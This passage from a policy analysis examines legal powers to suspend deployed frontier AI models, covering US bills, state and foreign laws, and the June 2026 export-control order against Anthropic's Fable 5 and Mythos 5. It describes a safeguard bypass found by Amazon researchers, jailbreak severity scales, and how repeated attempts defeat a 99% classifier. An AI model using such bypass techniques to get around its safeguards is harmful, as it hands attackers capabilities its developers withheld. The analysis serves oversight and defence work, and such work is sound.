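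The SAFE AI Act is a draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft also has an emergency power, which matters more for models already in use. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors describe it as "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. It resembles the "imminent hazard" power that Joseph Califano used against phenformin, because the danger alone is enough to justify using it. The sponsors also promise due process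 and civil penalties.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately after the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the regular testing system might not begin until December 2028. Until then, the Secretary would have few of the test results that the Act is supposed to provide, and so could act hastily or not at all.

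Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models, whereas under the SAFE AI Act the government would test them directly.

Licensing would give the regulator leverage over AI developers similar to the FDA's over drug companies, but the power to refuse a licence is separate from the power to withdraw one. To work like FDA approval, an AI licensing law would need to set grounds for withdrawing a licence and let the regulator suspend it while the company argued its case. Without these powers, the regulator would have less control after release, when it could see how people used the model.

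The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models, according to Kyler's (2026) newspaper column *Legislation to control AI is promising*. It would also require developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. The bill began as part of a much longer draft. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after publishing that draft.

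Trahan published a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. It also uses independent verification organisations, but has no binding federal safety standards. Their absence gives a regulator room to deal with unforeseen dangers, but could make a decision to block a model harder to defend. The regulator would have to persuade a judge that its view of the danger is reasonable, because it could not point to a binding test that the model failed.

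Much would depend on who chooses and pays the verifiers under both MONITOR and FRONTIER. Private testers could ease the shortage of government experts, but the FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff shows the risk of using testers paid by the company they check.

### Will Congress pass any of them?

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Trump has objected to measures that could slow the industry, AP reports.

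The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that members of both parties support mandatory rules for the most advanced models, although divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrive, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

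Developers are also trying to influence the result. In October, Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is a critic's judgement, but the risk is real, because a federal law with narrow grounds for blocking models could replace the informal pressure the government uses today with something weaker.

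### American states

States have gone further than Congress in passing laws, but these laws mainly make developers disclose more. *United States*, a survey of new safety requirements by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, describes four such state laws. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

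None of the duties that Tam lists would let a state agency order a deployed model offline. A state attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction under a general law, such as one against unfair business practices. The attorney general would have to show that the developer had broken that law, which could be difficult if the only evidence was a worrying test result.

A state could try to pass its own suspension power. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on developers. Trahan's revision would let state laws stand if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills also leave room for stronger state laws. Political opposition may still stop a state from acting. In February the White House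 told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill that mainly required safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

### China and South Korea

China's regulators can order a provider to suspend a generative AI service if it seriously breaches the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, or if it breaches them and refuses to correct the problem. The rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. Regulators can also arrange technical measures, such as blocking access, against a foreign service that breaks the rules.

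The Chinese rules cover a wide range of faults, including illegal content and misuse of personal data. They don't focus on dangerous capabilities, and they exclude models that organisations develop or use without offering them to the public. A regulator could use the rules to shut down a chatbot quickly, but would have weaker legal grounds to act against a company's dangerous internal use of the same model.

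South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. If the Minister of Science and ICT investigates a company and finds a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. Stopping the violation might mean suspending the model, but the Act has no separate recall procedure. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial amount for a large developer.

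### The powers compared

The table includes both existing laws and proposals. A dash marks a detail that Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the American bills doesn't give.

| Power | Who decides | Finding needed | How fast | Appeal | Deployed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request (in force) | European Commission | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed timetable | EU courts, at the latest after a fine | Yes |
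| EU interim measure (in force) | European Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Before proceedings open | EU courts; order stays in force unless a judge suspends it | Yes, but older models have until August 2027 to comply |
| Chinese service suspension (in force) | Regulators | Serious or uncorrected breach | At once if serious | Administrative review or courts | Yes, if offered to the public |
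| South Korean corrective order (in force) | Minister of Science and ICT | Breach of the AI Basic Act | After an investigation | Administrative appeal or courts | Yes, if the breach involves them |
| California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut AI laws (enacted) | No suspension power in Tam's summary | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Reporting and audit duties only |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | As soon as practicable after the order | Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Yes |
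| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Serious and immediate danger, for an emergency order | Emergency power starts soon after enactment | Sponsors promise due process | Probably, through emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Model fails to get approval | Before release | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Model is dangerous; no binding safety standards | — | — | — |

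## What happened when the US government forced two models offline in June 2026?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer three days after releasing them, in response to a Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

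### Distrust before the release

Anthropic had announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, but considered it too good at finding software flaws to offer to the public. The company gave access to 12 American technology and financial companies, then to about 40 more, so that they could fix their software before hackers had similar tools.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how a later expansion damaged security officials' trust in Anthropic. The administration approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the National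 Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic was also fighting the Defense Department in court. The department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Some observers therefore suspected the June order was a punishment. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, denied this.

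### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and officials hadn't objected. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak.

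Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

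Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. One official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and left the models running.

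Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes a copy obtained by Bloomberg. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any other country or to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

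In principle, American citizens and permanent residents could have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Co-founder Tom Brown took part in later negotiations and met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei took a hands-off role, according to Fortune (2026).

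The models did not return on 18 June, although some reports say they did. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick that day about the "continued unavailability" of the model. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and what criteria would decide when access returned.

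On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove.

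Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense because Anthropic and the government knew who would use it, whereas Fable 5 was open to the general public and relied much more on its safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At first, Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

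### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS uses such a letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect without public consultation. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

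The letter cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The first covers military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter didn't identify any such use of the models, and it also restricted people from allied countries. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process the law requires for identifying such technology. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters don't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

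The main legal dispute is about what Anthropic exports when it answers a foreign user's prompt. The model's weights stay on a server, and the user receives only text. Export law usually covers goods, software or technical information that leaves the country. It also covers "deemed exports", which occur when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States.

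BIS's earlier rules make it hard to call an ordinary chat a release. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

The government could argue that access gives away the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing access to a model with access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States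 as a deemed export. If the possibility of slow, difficult copying doesn't make that a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

Another theory treats the model's answers as the export. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack tool. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer. But most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with hacking, so the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers.

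Rozenshtein also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that House members doubted whether existing law already covered it, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to clarify existing law.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered its legal basis plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, but their argument is weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself.

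No court settled the question. A customer called Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Two accounts of the danger

Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that officials "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. In Sacks's view, a bypass that let people operate a cyber weapon was serious by definition.

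The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains why officials might reasonably have worried. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to give the public without strong safeguards. If people could easily bypass those safeguards, they would have the abilities that Anthropic meant to withhold.

Anthropic answered that the gap had let very little through. In the Amazon report, Fable identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Security teams use such demonstrations to understand and fix flaws, though attackers can also learn from them. When Anthropic repeated the work with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which it describes as less capable, they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

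This comparison is good evidence that the Amazon report didn't demonstrate any unusual ability, but it can't show by itself that the same technique would fail to unlock something worse. To find out, testers would have to use the technique on harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

Some of the competing claims have support from outside the two camps:

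| Claim | Who made it | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards | Both sides | Not in dispute |
| The bypass let users operate a cyber weapon | Sacks | The government has published no test results |
| Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks | Partial: an official and a source at Anthropic both told Axios that the company resisted, but they disagree about how much warning it got |
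| The report showed only defensive work | Anthropic | Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, agreed after reading the report, which Anthropic had given her |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | Partial: dozens of security experts wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good", a general comparison that doesn't confirm Anthropic's test results |

The experts' statement comes from an open letter reported by CyberScoop. Many of the signatories use these models to defend software, so they know the subject but also have a reason to want access. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, citing the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Only days before the order, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, which makes the government's side of the dispute harder to check.

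### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming.

An attacker can keep trying against a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repeated attempts might alert Anthropic's monitoring team, however, and the company says the few answers that get through don't contain enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new one.

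According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's post is the only source for this. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, it is harder to understand why the government considered the original Fable too dangerous to leave online.

Lutnick gave three reasons for lifting the restrictions, according to Sobhan. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own post is more specific:

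- Government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry, and is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

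Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for restoring them and doesn't guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm represented Legion LegalTech, so it isn't neutral, but Anthropic still can't be sure which new jailbreak would count as a change in circumstances.

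Other developers also face this threat. President Trump's June executive order made early government testing voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools" it can use if they don't take part.

### How well it worked as a recall

Anthropic disabled both models less than five hours after the letter with the order arrived, and about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Customers had no copies of the models to return.

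However, the shutdown was poorly matched to the danger. Amazon's report described a way around Fable's safeguards, which gave little reason to stop Mythos 5, a model that had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected organisations. Some allied governments were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Other models that Anthropic says could reproduce Amazon's findings stayed online.

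It was also strange that the letter restricted only foreigners, since an American criminal with a jailbreak would be as dangerous as a foreign one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable offline for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. This fits Sacks's account that the administration had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw the model. If the article is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to get a shutdown that it had no clear power to order directly.

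The lack of written reasons made the problem harder to solve. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed. An unnamed official told Axios that the model should stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Another person told Semafor about suspicions that a group linked to China had got access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Each concern would need a different remedy. A new classifier for Fable could address the jailbreak, but would do nothing about stolen access to Mythos.

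Anthropic had little chance to respond before the order. It already knew about the flaw from Amazon, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. But 90 minutes was probably too short to train and test a new classifier, so pausing access was probably the only realistic way to comply. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence from the government when it shut the models down. The makers of phenformin, by contrast, were entitled to a prompt hearing after the drug's emergency suspension.

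A short suspension can be reasonable even when officials have incomplete evidence of a serious danger, as EASA showed with the 737 MAX. But milder measures were available here. Anthropic could have sent more of Fable's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, or limited that work to vetted customers, while it trained the new classifier. Everyone else could have kept using the model. Sacks mentions only two options, a fix or a withdrawal.

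The repair, a classifier aimed at one technique, fits Anthropic's account of the danger better than Sacks's because it is a sensible response to a narrow jailbreak. If a single bypass could really have made Fable a cyber weapon available to the public, officials would have needed strong evidence that other techniques couldn't do the same before they let it return. CAISI's tests may have provided that evidence, but the government hasn't published them.

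## What evidence should be enough to suspend a model, and to restore it?

Anthropic and the White House agreed in June that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They disagreed about how much it mattered, and neither could point to a published standard. Anthropic later wrote that governments have no agreed rule for when to act on a jailbreak. To decide whether to suspend a model, an authority would need to know whether the finding is real, whether it adds danger beyond the tools people already have, and how widely people could use it. It would also need to consider whether a narrower measure could contain the danger.

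### Checking the finding

An authority should repeat the finding itself, using the version of the model that customers use, with the same safeguards switched on. To do this, it needs the exact prompts, the software around the model and the number of attempts. It also needs an expert to check whether the output works, because a model can write convincing hacking advice that doesn't.

The developer shouldn't make the final decision on whether the evidence is enough. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he writes that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't promise to act. The developers may sometimes be right about severity, since a researcher who has found a flaw has a reason to make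 it look important. The obvious remedy is to have a tester with no stake in either side assess the findings.

A finding can also be real but minor. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it calls this extra zone a safety margin. A programmer who gets a harmless request past a classifier that would normally block it has technically jailbroken the model but gained nothing dangerous. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this kind. The number of reported jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger because it will probably rise when a developer widens its safety margin.

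### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the model for it was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Anthropic's draft has four parts:

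- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many targets and types of attack the technique works on. If it works on only one software flaw, it scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
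- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks.

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell just before it was disclosed would have given attackers something no other tool could. If a model found it today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects it.

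The latest version of the idea is the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft. The framework has nearly the same four parts, each scored from 0 to 3, and capability gain again limits the total. A jailbreak gets the top score for gain if it makes the model about as useful to an attacker as one with no safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on the framework before then.

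Both versions give the most weight to capability gain, the point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed in June. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon's prompt was as simple as "fix this code", so the technique was easy to find and use. But if weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic claims, the capability gain was zero and the finding was only informational. If the technique gave access to Fable's full hacking abilities, as David Sacks claimed, the finding belonged near the top of the scale.

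### Comparing a model with what is already available

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools creates a problem when some of those tools are badly protected. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports running the same attacks against four frontier models and finding hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. If a criminal can get the same help from a poorly protected rival, a new jailbreak of a well-protected model adds little danger and gets a low score. But each developer could then excuse its own weaknesses by pointing to the others. A low score for this reason is a reason not to suspend one model alone, and the authority should also examine the rival.

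0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores techniques from 0 to 10, and up to 4 of the points depend on the share of tested developers and models that a technique affects. A technique that works on all of them gets all 4 points, while one that works on one developer out of five and one model out of ten gets 0.65. The other 6 points depend on how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every model therefore scores higher with 0DIN, while Anthropic's scale might give it a low score because attackers have so many alternatives. 0DIN's method is better for deciding which technique the industry should fix first, and Anthropic's is better for deciding whether one model is unusually dangerous.

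Testers also need tasks hard enough to distinguish between models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking tests. If a second model did the same, testers couldn't tell from the scores which was more dangerous.

The systems a model is connected to also matter. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that incidents should be judged by their consequences, such as unauthorized access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A jailbreak that gets a rude answer from a chatbot could expose customer records if used on a model that can open a company's files.

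Both scales cover only hacking. They don't rate help with biological weapons, or dangerous things a model does without being jailbroken. Anthropic says it will start on countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but its draft doesn't specify a level at which anyone should suspend a model.

### Who should write the scale?

Anthropic published its draft within weeks of losing two products over a finding that, by its own account, would score zero. Techzine describes the company as trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic belong to the Forum. All of these companies could lose money if an authority suspended a leading model, so they have an interest in requiring strong evidence for suspension.

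They also know more about jailbreaks than almost anyone else, and the draft isn't obviously slanted. Its ban on lowering a score works against developers, and comparing a model with existing tools would make sense no matter who proposed it. The greater risk is in how the scale is applied, because a developer that scores its own model can choose a comparison that suits it.

An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, and independent examiners would check that companies complied. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, although the agencies would still need developers'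 help to understand new models.

Public test results could also make the comparison fairer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in 54 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. In November, the tracker put the chance of breaking the chemical safeguards in one attempt at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An authority could use figures like these to check whether a suspect model's safeguards are unusually weak.

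### What one positive test is worth

Suppose 5% of the alarms that reach an authority are real, meaning the model gives attackers something dangerous they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The authority's test confirms 90% of the real alarms, but also 10% of the false ones.

Out of 1,000 alarms, 50 are real, and the test confirms 45 of them. It also confirms 95 of the 950 false alarms. That makes 140 positive results, of which only 45 are real:

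*chance that the alarm is real = 45 / (45 + 95) = 32%*

A second, independent team then tests those 140. It confirms about 40 of the 45 real alarms and 9 or 10 of the 95 false ones, so after two positive results the chance that an alarm is real is about 81%. If the second result is negative, the chance falls back to 5%, because the two tests are equally reliable and their opposite results cancel out.

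These numbers are hypothetical, and the answer depends heavily on the first, the share of alarms that are real. If half were real, a single positive test would make it 90% likely that an alarm was real. The starting figure should be higher for a working attack from an experienced laboratory than for a screenshot on social media. An authority could improve its estimates by recording how earlier alarms turned out.

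The jump to 81% also requires the tests to be independent. Two teams could easily make the same mistake, for example by judging whether code looks dangerous without running it. If the second team repeats the first team's verdict, right or wrong, in half of all cases, two positive results give only 45%. The second team should therefore use its own prompts, experts and way of checking the output.

### Choosing between a restriction and a suspension

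A 32% chance of danger isn't enough information to decide what to do. Suppose that suspending the model costs its developer and customers $20 million a day and ends the harm completely. A partial restriction, such as limiting security work to vetted customers, costs $2 million a day and removes 80% of the harm. Let H be the daily harm, in millions of dollars, if the danger is real. The expected daily costs are:

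- No action: 0.32 × H
- Restriction: 2 + 0.2 × 0.32 × H = 2 + 0.064H
- Full suspension: 20

The restriction is better than doing nothing when the harm it prevents, 0.256H, exceeds its cost of $2 million, which means H is above about $8 million. Full suspension is better than the restriction only when the additional harm it prevents, 0.064H, exceeds its additional cost of $18 million, which means H is above about $280 million. Between those two values of H, the restriction is the best choice.

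The same sum with other probabilities gives these thresholds:

| Chance that the danger is real | Restriction pays above | Full suspension pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (before any test) | $50 million a day | $1.8 billion a day |
| 32% (one positive test) | $8 million a day | $280 million a day |
| 81% (two independent positive tests) | $3 million a day | $110 million a day |

Whether full suspension is worthwhile depends heavily on how well the narrower restriction works. If the restriction removed only half of the harm, full suspension would be worthwhile above about $110 million a day, even after one test. If no restriction were possible, the threshold would be about $62 million a day. An authority that has prepared a good range of restrictions will therefore have to suspend models less often.

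The calculation also helps to show when another test is worth running. If H is $200 million, the restriction is best after one positive test, but full suspension would be best after two. There is about a 36% chance that the second test will be positive, and switching to suspension would then save about $14 million a day. If H is $100 million, a second test wouldn't change the decision, because the restriction is best whether the result is positive or negative.

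### What the calculation leaves out

An authority can lift a suspension, but it can't undo a death or retrieve stolen medical records. It therefore has reason to suspend a model at a lower probability than the table suggests, especially when a short suspension would allow time for a better test.

A daily average can also hide a danger that is rare but severe. If a model creates a 1% chance each day of an attack that causes $30 billion in damage, H is $300 million, which is enough to justify suspension after one positive test. But no attack would happen on 99 days out of 100, so officials who waited to see some damage first would probably decide that the model was safe.

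A longer investigation also raises the cost of a suspension. At $20 million a day, a suspension as long as June's 18 days of export controls would cost $360 million. The daily cost may fall as customers switch to other models, or rise as small companies that depend on the model run out of money. The harm from the jailbreak can also grow if it spreads. The authority should redo this calculation every few days and include the benefits lost during a suspension. Some customers use these models to find and repair flaws in their own software, so taking one offline could leave hospitals and banks easier to attack.

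The FAA's TARAM estimate for the 737 MAX shows how one bad guess about pilots made a careful calculation unreliable. An authority therefore shouldn't treat $280 million as a precise limit. If its guesses for H range from $5 million to $5 billion, the calculation can't decide the matter, and the authority needs to learn more about H before testing the jailbreak again.

### The dispute over the burden of proof

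People who favour precaution argue that a government can't wait for proof when the developer holds most of the evidence and an attacker may need only a few hours to cause harm. EASA's early grounding of the 737 MAX supports their argument.

The main objection to a low standard of proof is that it gives officials arbitrary power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that in June nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. It warns that an administration could use such power to punish companies it dislikes. Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI but considers the June process worse in some ways, because the FDA must decide on technical grounds and follow rules set by Congress.

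Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* predicts that unexplained orders will lead companies to delay new models. There is little evidence of this so far. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 after the June order, and Techzine suggests that the Fable case had frightened the company. But Cato notes that the White House had reportedly asked for the delay, so the delay doesn't show that companies are holding back models on their own initiative.

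Suspensions could also discourage people from disclosing flaws. If one report can take a product offline within a day, a developer has less reason to look for flaws or invite outsiders to do so, and a competitor has a reason to call the government before calling the developer. Anthropic has so far encouraged disclosure, opening a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned. But it was under close scrutiny at the time, and other developers may behave differently. Gleave writes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, so a large drop in disclosure would leave the industry with very little.

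The figures above suggest that the standard of proof should depend on the measure and the possible harm, though both sides tend to argue as though one standard should cover every measure. If the possible harm is $1 billion a day, the restriction is worth its cost once the probability of harm reaches 0.25%, and going on to full suspension is worth the added cost at 9%. If the harm is $100 million a day, those thresholds rise to 2.5% and 90%. A rule such as "more likely than not" would therefore be too strict for a cheap restriction against a disaster, and too lenient for shutting down a popular model over a moderate risk.

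An authority that acts early will often look wrong. If it suspends models at a 32% chance of danger, about two out of three suspensions will turn out to be false alarms, even if every decision was sensible at the time. The public will accept this only if the suspensions are short and the authority can show why it acted.

### Limits on emergency orders

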